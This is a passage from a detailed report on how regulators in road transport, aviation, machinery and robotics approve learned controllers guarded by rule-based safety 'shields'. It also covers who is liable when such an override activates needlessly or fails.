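The GTR draft contained a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025), CLEPA and OICA, the associations of car suppliers and manufacturers, submitted a paper in December 2025 to clarify that statement. The paper had been revised at least twice by the time GlobalAutoRegs listed it with the draft. In October 2026 Japan asked the working group to consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan is concerned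 that such systems are hard to inspect, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. A shield does not solve these problems, but a log of its decisions would at least let an investigator reconstruct why the shield applied the brakes.

The Netherlands proposed a different solution later that month. Authorities would audit an "AI management system" that covers the manufacturer's data, model development, validation and changes, so that individual models would need neither special AI tests nor a new approval after each update. This could save much repeated work for a vehicle whose shield and operating conditions stay fixed. But a manufacturer could follow all its procedures and still release a controller that places ten times as many demands on the shield, so the audit should also cover the limit on the demand rate.

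### The American objections

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards. NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards and order recalls. The law requires the standards to be objective, so that manufacturers can determine whether they comply. Most of the new UN provisions do not fit this model.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported adoption of the GTR but set out the industry's objections in February. It mainly disputed the sentence "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", where ADS stands for automated driving system. It called this unachievable because sensors can be obscured, other road users behave unpredictably and vehicles need distance to stop.

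These examples only partly support the objection. The sentence prohibits *causing* collisions, and a vehicle that brakes correctly but still hits a pedestrian who jumps out 3 m ahead has arguably not caused the collision. The objection is stronger where the system makes a mistake. The shuttle's risk budget allows one serious rear-end collision from needless braking in 100 million hours. The shuttle would cause that collision, so a literal reading rules out any such budget. The alternative the Alliance suggests, a standard based on unreasonable risk, is easier to reconcile with how engineers design shields.

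It raised several other points:

- Nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver.
- Traffic laws differ between states and often call for judgement, so a federal standard cannot simply require compliance with them.
- Reviewing a safety case before sale amounts to type approval, for which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff.
- The rules do not specify how often audits take place, what qualifications reviewers need, or whether a reviewer may work for the manufacturer.
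- Detailed files could expose trade secrets and become evidence in lawsuits.

The objection about measurement also counts against the industry's preferred solution. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving "do not yet exist". Until they do, the choice is between a safety case and no comparable check before sale. As a compromise, the Alliance suggests requiring manufacturers to keep a safety case, which NHTSA would audit after the vehicles are on the road. That would be quicker and need fewer staff, but it has a serious drawback for shields: it could take years on the road to discover that a shield misses too many demands.

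Other American comments were more favourable. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and vehicles, supported the draft's focus on performance instead of prescribed designs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a "safety assurance" approach in place of explicit performance metrics. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and behaviour after a crash. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The United States may therefore adopt much of the draft's content first as voluntary guidance.

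In the United States, NHTSA already requires incident reports for automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. In March 2026 it sought to extend the scheme for three years in a streamlined form (NHTSA, 2026). The Alliance wants the UN reporting thresholds to match the US ones. It points out that a modern car may need towing after a minor knock to a sensor, and that "medical attention" could include buying a plaster at a pharmacy. Matching thresholds would also make it easier to compare fleets across countries.

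China's representative told the drafters in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft UN GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One of these appears to be the requirement in GB 44721:2026 that Level 3 systems be able to change lanes. A manufacturer with a UN approval should therefore expect further work before it can sell the same vehicle in China.

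### The shuttle's approval file

The developer of the city shuttle wants EU approval. The shuttle drives at up to 40 km/h on mapped routes, which fits the predefined-area category, and a fleet of 1,000 is within the annual limit of 1,500 registrations. Annex I of the EU regulation lists what the file must contain. The table gives the entries that matter most for the shield, with figures from the earlier examples.

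| Part of the file | What the developer enters | What the authority should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain and basic performance (17.1) | The mapped routes, up to 40 km/h, and the permitted weather | How does the shuttle recognise that the weather is getting too bad? |
| Functions, components and layout (17.2 to 17.4) | A diagram of the learned controller, the shield with its own radar, the switch, the backup computer and the reserve battery | Where do the signals and power supplies of the controller and the shield meet? |
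| Emergency operation (17.5.2) | The override rule, with its assumptions about brakes, delay and sensor error | What happens if an obstacle first appears inside the stopping distance? |
| Acceptance criteria (17.5.3) | Severe harm from hitting obstacles at most once in 10 million hours; at most one demand per 100 hours; at most 9 misses in a million demands | Is the total over all hazards no worse than for a manually driven bus on the same routes? |
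| How the driving logic is determined (17.6.3) | The training data and version of the controller; the rules and proof of the shield | Does the code in the vehicle match the code in the proof? |
| Faults and fallback (17.6.4 and 17.6.5) | A stop at the kerb within 60 seconds or, failing that, in the lane; no movement after a collision | Does the reserve battery last for the whole manoeuvre? |
| Requests to an operator (17.6.6) | The conditions in which the shuttle asks for remote help | What does the shuttle do if nobody answers? |
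| Verification and validation (17.7) | Simulated demands, track tests, fault injection and the choice of scenarios | How many of the simulated demands are independent? |

The entry for emergency operation needs figures for the shuttle's top speed. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with weak braking of 3 m/s², a delay of 0.2 s and a distance reading up to 0.5 m too long, the shield has to act 23.3 m before an obstacle. The radar must therefore detect obstacles reliably at a somewhat greater distance. If the developer can demonstrate reliable detection only up to 20 m, it has to lower the top speed or prove that the shuttle always brakes harder than 3 m/s².

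The EU rules also limit requests to a remote operator, who may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the shuttle is stationary but may not drive the shuttle. The shuttle's fallback therefore cannot depend on someone steering it to the kerb from a control room.

If the developer buys the shield from a supplier, the file becomes harder to assemble. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and its approval authority suggested that No. 185 could allow an automated driving system to be approved separately, before it is installed in a particular vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments, but they warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Even with separate approval, the shuttle's developer would still have to test the shield, controller and vehicle together, because the shield depends heavily on the vehicle's brakes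 and the controller's demand rate.

The authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the file and runs its own tests. On the track, it could repeat the developer's comparison of simulated and actual stopping distances in 20 scenarios it chooses. It would learn more from this than from another 20 ordinary braking tests.

After approval, the developer has to monitor the fleet and report on its safety. If a shuttle's backup brake fails and the shuttle rolls past the point where it should have stopped, the developer should investigate this as a safety failure even if nobody is hurt. Under No. 185, the developer would also have to report the event.

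Software relevant to the approval carries an identification number, so the authority can tell which version it approved. Suppose the developer replaces controller version 12 with version 13. If version 13 keeps to the same routes and manoeuvres and creates no more demands, the developer mainly has to update the entries on driving logic and validation and agree with the authority on whether the approval needs an extension. If version 13 also overtakes parked vans, as in the earlier example, the developer must also revise the entries on fallback and test scenarios and wait for the authority's decision before releasing it.

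## Getting aircraft, machinery and robots approved

The road rules leave it to the developer to explain what a shield is and why it should count towards approval. Aviation has a published standard for the whole arrangement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269-21. ASTM International, a standards organisation, developed it for uncrewed aircraft, but it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

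### What F3269 requires

F3269 calls the learned controller a "complex function". The term covers anything not developed to accepted aerospace practice, such as a neural network or a car part whose source code is unavailable. Four parts surround it, with the same roles as in the first braking example: an *input manager*, a *safety monitor*, a *switch* and one or more *recovery functions*, the standard's term for backup policies. The input manager must also check that independent measurements are consistent.

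All four parts must be "assured", meaning that enough evidence exists of rigorous development, but the complex function need not be. The rigour required depends on what could happen if the complex function failed. In *ASTM F3269*, which describes the revision that led to the 2021 edition of the standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues give the example of a complex function whose task would normally call for design assurance level A, the highest in aviation. The parts around it then need level A.

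Several of the standard's 32 numbered requirements concern two limits that the designer must set. Crossing the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, activates the backup, and crossing the outer limit, called the predefined bounds, counts as a failure of the shield. In the braking example, the outer limit is the obstacle and the inner limit is the stopping distance plus a margin.

The designer must also determine the shield's "coverage", the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some backup can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a drone is meant to fly at up to 120 m. Its monitor works up to 100 m, one backup (landing at once) works below 60 m, and another (returning to base) works above 40 m. Coverage then ends at 100 m, so the designer must forbid higher flight or add a monitor.

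The coverage formula has a weakness, because it counts a point as covered even if the monitor is for one problem and the backup is for another. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the monitor must be able to trigger a *suitable* backup. Designers should therefore check monitors and backups in pairs.

ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. It only recommends that the designer choose an activation threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the standard gives no figure for that rate. An aircraft that overrides its controller far too often could therefore still comply.

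Five non-mandatory appendices contain the worked examples. The first covers a ground collision avoidance system in which the unassured function is the pilot, who can still become disoriented or unconscious despite being licensed. The others cover an autopilot based on machine learning, a neural network that adapts the flight control of an uncrewed aircraft, risk-based operation, and a calculation of timing and delay.

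### Upgrading the controller after certification

According to F3269, one benefit of the arrangement is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. Hobbs and colleagues go further, writing that verification need not be repeated when the primary controller changes.

Both claims hold for the proof of the override rule. But none of the 32 requirements limits how often the complex function may trigger the monitor, so a retrained controller that triggers it ten times as often would still comply. The upgrade clause also states a purpose rather than granting permission, so an authority that accepts the standard can still ask for the checks that any retraining calls for.

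Brat and Pai found that their recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly agree with F3269. The main difference is that they insist on assuring the learned controller as well. F3269 does advise designers not to use a shield to compensate for poor design of the complex function. Brat and Pai reply that an assessor can recognise a poor design only by assessing it.

They are also stricter about common causes of failure. A condition that makes the controller fail must not disable the monitor or the backup, whereas F3269 only recommends partitioning and modularity. The developer should also verify the backup from any viable state in which the monitor may activate it, and record the monitor's data for later analysis.

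NASA's position is safer, but it means each new version of the controller needs some assurance of its own. Nagarajan and colleagues mention earlier research that points to a compromise, in which the complex function gets partial credit for the assurance its developer has already done.

### A check against military criteria

MIL-HDBK-516C contains the criteria the US military uses to judge whether an aircraft is airworthy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how a neural network behind a barrier-function shield could satisfy them. They went through the relevant criteria in sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computers and software), and kept the handbook's own verification methods unchanged where they were practicable.

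Only two criteria needed a new approach. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events, and 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function. Nobody can verify a complex neural network completely, so Rowanhill and colleagues replaced direct verification with an argument that all commands pass through the shield, that the shield lets through only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and that engineers have derived those constraints correctly from a valid model of the aircraft.

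The argument is only a partial answer to 14.3.3, since it covers no hazard outside the shield's constraints. It also takes a lot of work. Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is 11 proofs and mathematical analyses, and only one item is listed as performance analysis and testing.

The result is encouraging but narrow, because the study used an abstract design instead of a real aircraft and, for lack of time, left out sections 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behaviour. A criterion about handling in flight could be harder to satisfy than either of the two the study identified.

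### How fighter pilots came to accept an automatic override

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which recovered the F-16 after its student pilot lost consciousness, is the best-documented shield in service. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map to determine when to intervene, and its pull-up reaches 5 g.

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists its design criteria in order of priority:

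1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Saving the aircraft is the lowest priority. Under the first rule, the system may manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The second rule accounts for the fact that pilots can switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

To apply the second rule, engineers had to find out what pilots consider needless. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety. The engineers measured the result in seconds, whereas earlier systems had used height above the ground. On each approach, the system has to act late enough that pilots don't consider the recovery premature, but while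 the hardest recovery can still avoid the ground. The time between these two limits is called the "nuisance budget".

To test the system, crews had to fly at mountains. Skoog planned to simulate every run first and begin with at least 4 seconds to spare before a recovery would come too late. On selected runs the crews would then reduce this margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failure. If the runs were independent and representative, this supports a failure rate below about 2 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

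Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was the absence of false alarms. The pilots also valued the system's reliability, the familiar manoeuvre, and two arrows on the display that move together as an activation approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could misuse those arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, which would raise the demand rate.

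The Air Force took longer to accept the system than engineers took to develop it. The system worked in the early 1990s, but the programme was halted because of the accident data then available. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the earlier analysis had not adjusted for flying hours. After obtaining those hours, Mapes could show that most deaths in fighter aircraft came from pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure. The system entered service in 2014.

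Counts of the pilots and aircraft saved by Auto GCAS differ. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. These counts also leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate.

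### Why the record does not transfer to a learned controller

Engineers are now trying to bring the system to small civil aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version for the FAA in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*. It prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They then checked it against recorded positions from over 8,000 real flights, totalling a little more than 3,000 hours. It would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of the flights, mostly near airports. That is at least one needless activation every 75 minutes or so, and most pilots would surely switch off a system that intervened that often.

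*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, an FAA-sponsored roadmap by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), classes an activation that is merely early or unnecessary as a nuisance, but one that creates a risk of collision where there was none as a safety failure, even if the pilot could correct it. For safety failures, LeClair and colleagues borrow the risk ratio used for the systems that keep airliners apart. This allows a small probability that the system causes a collision, provided that it prevents far more collisions than it causes.

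A success rate of 98.5% is good for this purpose because human pilots seldom need the system to intervene. According to LeClair and colleagues, US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the baseline year of 2019. Even if all of them had been collisions with the ground, a system that prevented 98.5% would have left one fatal accident in about 7 million hours. If a learned controller needed the same system to intervene every 100 hours, there would be one crash in about 6,700 hours. A developer who cites the fighter system as a precedent therefore has to show that the new controller needs its shield as rarely as a trained pilot does.

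The order of priorities may not transfer either. "Do not impede" ranks above "prevent collisions" because a competent pilot is flying and can disable the system. A driverless shuttle has no such pilot, so its developer should set the threshold by the total risk of harm.

### EASA and the SAE/EUROCAE standard in 2026

F3269 deals with the parts around a learned function. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for the learned function itself, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before use. It applies up to design assurance level C, two levels below the highest. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue.

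The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A study of the gaps for reinforcement learning is to follow by June 2027.

Shielded controllers may still be possible under the level C ceiling. ARP4754A, the aviation guideline for developing systems, allows two independent parts to share a requirement, much as ISO 26262 does. For a catastrophic failure, one part can take level A and the other a lower level, but no lower than C. A level A shield around a level C controller trained by supervised learning might therefore fit both documents. A controller trained by reinforcement learning would not fit, nor would one with no assurance at all, although F3269 would accept the latter.

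The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not finished its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific authorities in September lists only the first proposal.

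EASA has updated its guidance faster than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA expects evidence that the learned system itself performs safely within its declared operating conditions, including evidence about its training data. This is closer to NASA's position than to F3269. Under one passage, an AI tool that an approved organisation uses in its work may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning would favour shields, but a developer should not assume that the passage extends to a controller in flight.

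### When a machine needs outside assessment

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the older Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but for the categories in Part A of Annex I they need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Two of these categories concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The other is machinery with built-in systems of this kind, for which the notified body assesses only those systems.

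Many engineers conclude that putting a conventional shield around a learned controller avoids outside assessment, and the definitions mostly support them. A safety function is one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A neural network that tells a robot arm how to pick up parcels protects nobody, so it is not a safety function. The shield that stops the arm when someone comes near is a safety function, but it has no learned component if it consists of a laser scanner and a fixed rule.

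This reading depends on the details of the design, as four versions of the arm show.

| Version of the robot arm | Does the safety function learn? | Notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller; the shield uses a laser scanner and a fixed rule | No | Not on this ground |
| The same, but the shield relies on a neural network that detects people and keeps learning in use | Yes | Yes |
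| The same, but the manufacturer freezes the network before sale | Disputed | Possibly |
| No separate shield; the risk assessment relies on the learned controller to slow down near people | Yes, if the controller keeps learning | Yes, in that case |

The third version is the difficult one because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Taken literally, the term would not cover a frozen network. The recitals partly support this reading, since they exclude software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions. But the network's behaviour still came from machine learning, and freezing it does not make it easier to inspect. A manufacturer with a frozen detector in its shield should ask a notified body early, since a wrong guess could keep the machine off the market.

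An engineer can easily create the fourth version by accident. Writing in the risk assessment that the controller "normally keeps its distance from people" gives the controller a protective role.

A learned controller must still meet some requirements when no notified body is involved. Under Annex III, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A shield is an obvious way to ensure this. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings if that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If a safety system is software-based, the machine must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded. The manufacturer keeps this data for one year and a log of safety software versions for five.

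### Safety components under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second condition is broader than the machinery definition. The parcel arm's learned controller could qualify under this condition, because a malfunction might swing the arm at someone.

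Under Article 6, it is "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties, only if the product also requires third-party assessment under one of the product laws that the Act lists. An arm with a conventional shield usually doesn't require this assessment, so it usually isn't high-risk. An arm with a learning safety function would need assessment by a notified body and would therefore be high-risk.

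The Act's high-risk duties apply to aircraft and road vehicles only indirectly. The EU must take those duties into account when it writes the rules for each sector. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, and EASA's proposal of November 2025 is the first result.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties because the supporting standards were late. The duties were moved from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment. The agreement behind the amendments was also meant to spare machinery makers two parallel regimes by placing AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The start date of that regulation did not change, so a safety function that learns will need assessment by a notified body from January 2027, before the postponed duties begin.

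### Industrial robots and robots that balance

ISO 10218:2025 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the installer's responsibility to do its own risk assessment. The 2011 edition set one default reliability level for safety functions, while the 2025 edition sets more specific requirements for individual functions. It also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

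One method in that guidance, speed and separation monitoring, is in effect a shield. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, so the required distance is the sum of:

- how far the person can walk until the robot has stopped;
- how far the robot moves before its brakes act;
- its braking distance;
- allowances for measurement errors and for a hand or arm that the sensor detects late.

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts after 0.1 s and takes another 0.3 s to stop. With the usual walking speed of 1.6 m/s and 0.2 m for the allowances, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. This uses the corrected switching-distance formula for the braking car, with a walking person added. At 2 m/s and the same deceleration, the distance grows to 2.12 m. A retrained controller that moves the arm faster therefore makes the shield intervene more often, but the rule stays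 valid as long as it uses the arm's actual speed.

The calculation assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, which is false for a robot that falls over without power. ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability, including legged robots. Until it is finished, manufacturers have to justify how they handle falls in their own risk assessments. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit a person at least 1.7 m away by toppling, so the separation distance should include the robot's height.

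A walking robot's need to balance also complicates the legal position. If the robot has to sit down before it can switch off, its balance controller is part of the protective measure. Developers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which puts a learned component in the safety function and raises the same uncertainty about frozen networks. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by using a conventional controller for sitting down and the learned one only for walking.

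### What each field accepts as evidence

| | Aircraft | Machinery | Industrial robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | The aviation authority, before use | The manufacturer, or a notified body if a safety function learns | The robot's manufacturer, then the installer at each site |
| **Evidence for the shield** | Assurance that matches the worst outcome, coverage, and timing | A risk assessment and a reliability level for each safety function | The same, plus measured stopping times and distances |
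| **Evidence for the learned controller** | None under F3269; its own assurance under NASA's and EASA's approach | That it stays within its task and movement space | Little, if the risk assessment gives it no protective role |
| **Needless activations** | A false-alarm rate that the designer should specify | No general numerical limit | No general numerical limit |

Approval rules for aircraft and robots differ largely because overrides have different consequences. A robot arm that stops needlessly loses its owner some production, so the owner has good reason to fix it and the rules don't need to cover needless stops. The rules for aircraft do need to cover needless overrides, because an aircraft that pulls up needlessly can hurt someone.

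A developer who sells the same shield for a drone and a robot arm can reuse the proof of the override rule and the timing analysis of the computer. The backup needs new evidence, because the drone has to keep flying, whereas the arm can usually stop. The demand rate, which is how often the shield has to intervene, also needs new evidence. An aviation authority may ask for it. A factory owner probably won't but should, because frequent demands make a hidden fault in the shield more dangerous.

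## Who is liable when an override activates

Approval allows a developer to sell a shielded vehicle, but it does not protect the developer from claims after an accident. The injured person may be able to claim from several companies and people, and each can argue that another caused the harm. Who finally pays depends on the country and on whether the shield acted needlessly, handed over to a backup policy that did harm, failed to act, or was switched off or overruled by a person.

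### The law in force

The EU's rules on claims against manufacturers are changing this month. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. As corrected in May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and the recitals, as printed in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), include software that customers access only through a network.

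Four of its rules matter most for shields:

- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company may rebut each presumption.
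- While the manufacturer can still supply updates, it remains responsible for defects in its software and for missing safety updates.
- If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others.

A shuttle sold in November 2026 stays under the older law, but retraining its controller may bring it under the new one. Under the recitals, a substantial modification by software update counts as a new placing on the market. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and raises the risk or changes the hazard. Retraining that makes the controller start to overtake parked vans might qualify. An agreed envelope of permitted changes could help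 the developer, because those changes would have been foreseen in the risk assessment. No court has decided how much retraining amounts to a substantial modification.

EU member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Progress was still uneven in January (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not (CMS, *Transposition Time Updates*).

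Germany has met the deadline. The Bundestag voted on 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and the new act applies from 9 December. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the act's practical effect on software to become clear only with the first judgments. Reed Smith reported that the draft abolished the old caps on liability.

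German law also makes the vehicle's *keeper* liable. This is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it, in this case the shuttle company. The keeper must compensate people the vehicle injures in operation, regardless of fault, unless the cause was force majeure. A software failure doesn't count as force majeure because it comes from within the vehicle. Where an automated driving function caused the harm, the Road Traffic Act caps this liability at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property, twice the usual limits. Injured people can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer.

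A driverless vehicle in Germany needs a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the automated function remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor is liable only for their own fault, which the claimant has to prove, whereas the law presumes that a driver in the car was at fault unless the driver disproves it. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

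In Great Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adapts this rule to a new authorisation scheme. It also gives the *user-in-charge*, the person in the driving seat, immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. This immunity does not cover claims for compensation, and it ends if the person fails to take over within the time that a valid request allows. The government plans to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027. No court has yet applied the insurer rule to a shield.

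American claims rest mostly on state law. A claimant can argue negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, or a defect in the product's design or warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out Florida's two tests for a design defect: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

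| Possible defendant | EU, with German traffic law | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle maker | Defective product, without fault | Defective product, usually in a claim by the insurer | Design defect, missing warning or negligence |
| Shield supplier | Defective component | Defective component | Design defect or negligence |
| Supplier of the learned controller | Defective component, even if it is only software | Uncertain if it supplied only software; negligence | Negligence; courts differ on whether software alone is a product |
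| Operator | Negligence, and liability without fault if it is also the keeper | Negligence | Negligence |
| Keeper | Liability without fault, up to a cap | Mainly for its own negligence | Differs by state, mostly negligence |
| Insurer | Direct claim by the injured person | Pays first, then recovers | Usually pays on behalf of the insured |
| User | Driver: presumed fault; passenger: normally none | Immune from prosecution for the driving, within limits | Driver: negligence; passenger: normally none |

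### The override was needless and caused harm

Suppose the shuttle brakes hard for a manhole cover and a car runs into it from behind, injuring a passenger in the shuttle and the driver of the car. Under the directive, the passenger can claim full compensation from the shuttle's maker if a defect caused the needless braking, because another person's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability. The car driver may receive less if they were following too closely. In Germany both can also claim from the shuttle's keeper. In Britain the shuttle's insurer pays if the shuttle at least partly caused the accident, but no court has decided whether an automated vehicle that brakes needlessly "causes" the collision behind it.

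The shield supplier is the next party likely to face a claim if its radar or threshold was at fault. The supplier of the learned controller has a good defence, since the controller's proposed action, to drive on, was correct. The operator may be liable if it had noticed repeated needless stops and kept the fleet on the road.

If a shield brakes on a clear road, a European court may well presume a defect, because this looks like an obvious malfunction. The maker could reply that even a well-designed shield sometimes brakes needlessly, and that a threshold low enough to prevent this would miss more cases where braking is needed. No court has decided whether this argument rebuts the presumption. Florida has a comparable presumption for products that malfunction in normal use. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that it survived a recent challenge, when an appeals court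 upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar question in the claim of a driver who suffered a stroke after his side airbags inflated when his car ran over uneven ground. The court held that the manufacturer had to use the safety measures that the state of science and technology allowed, not merely those customary in the industry. If needless activation remained possible, the manufacturer had to warn of it. The court sent the case back for further findings and did not hold that every needless activation proves a defect. A shield developer in Germany should expect to be asked whether a better design was possible and whether it warned users of any remaining risk of needless activation.

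American disputes over unwanted automatic braking have mostly been class actions in which owners say they paid too much for a defective car, and the outcomes favour manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Honda | The jury found for Honda, eight years after the original lawsuit. |
| Nissan | A federal appeals court dissolved the class in November 2024; the parties reached a settlement in principle in October 2025. |
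| Subaru | Settled, with $5,000 for each of nine named owners, about $2.4 million for their lawyers, repayment of repair costs and a longer warranty. |
| Volkswagen | Settled while denying the allegations; longer warranty for the braking system. |
| Hyundai | New lawsuit over the Tucson, reported in March 2026. |

By the time it went to trial, the Honda case covered only certain CR-V and Accord models in some states. According to Carscoops, Honda conceded that the system was not flawless but argued that imperfection alone is not a legal defect. In the Nissan case, the appeals court wanted each claim evaluated individually (CBT News, *Nissan wins court ruling to decertify class action over faulty AEB systems*), which usually makes small claims too expensive to pursue. *Nissan, Drivers Reach Deal To End Faulty Brake Claims* (Field, 2025) reports the later settlement. *Subaru EyeSight Class-Action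 Lawsuit Ends With Payouts, Extra Warranty Coverage* (Williams) gives the Subaru terms, and Top Class Actions (2026) describes the Hyundai complaint.

These results are a poor guide to injury cases. The owners had to show a defect common to many cars and a financial loss, whereas an injured passenger has to explain one accident. The EU directive does not cover the owners' kind of loss, because it excludes damage to the defective product itself and purely economic loss.

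Manufacturers have had a much weaker position when a needless activation has killed people. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which MCAS had acted on a false sensor reading. In return, the families gave up claims for punitive damages. Because Boeing conceded liability, the case produced no ruling on how often a protective function may activate needlessly.

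### The override was right but the backup policy caused harm

The Cruise crash in San Francisco is the clearest example, although no court ever judged the pull-over that dragged the pedestrian. Cruise settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. The penalties that followed concerned what the company had told the authorities:

- The California Public Utilities Commission imposed $112,500 in June 2024 for withholding information.
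- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports.
- Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in November 2024 to avoid prosecution for a false report to NHTSA.

The total of about $2.1 million was small compared with the loss of the company's business in California, where the motor vehicle department had suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the crash. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime for companies in its scheme to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false.

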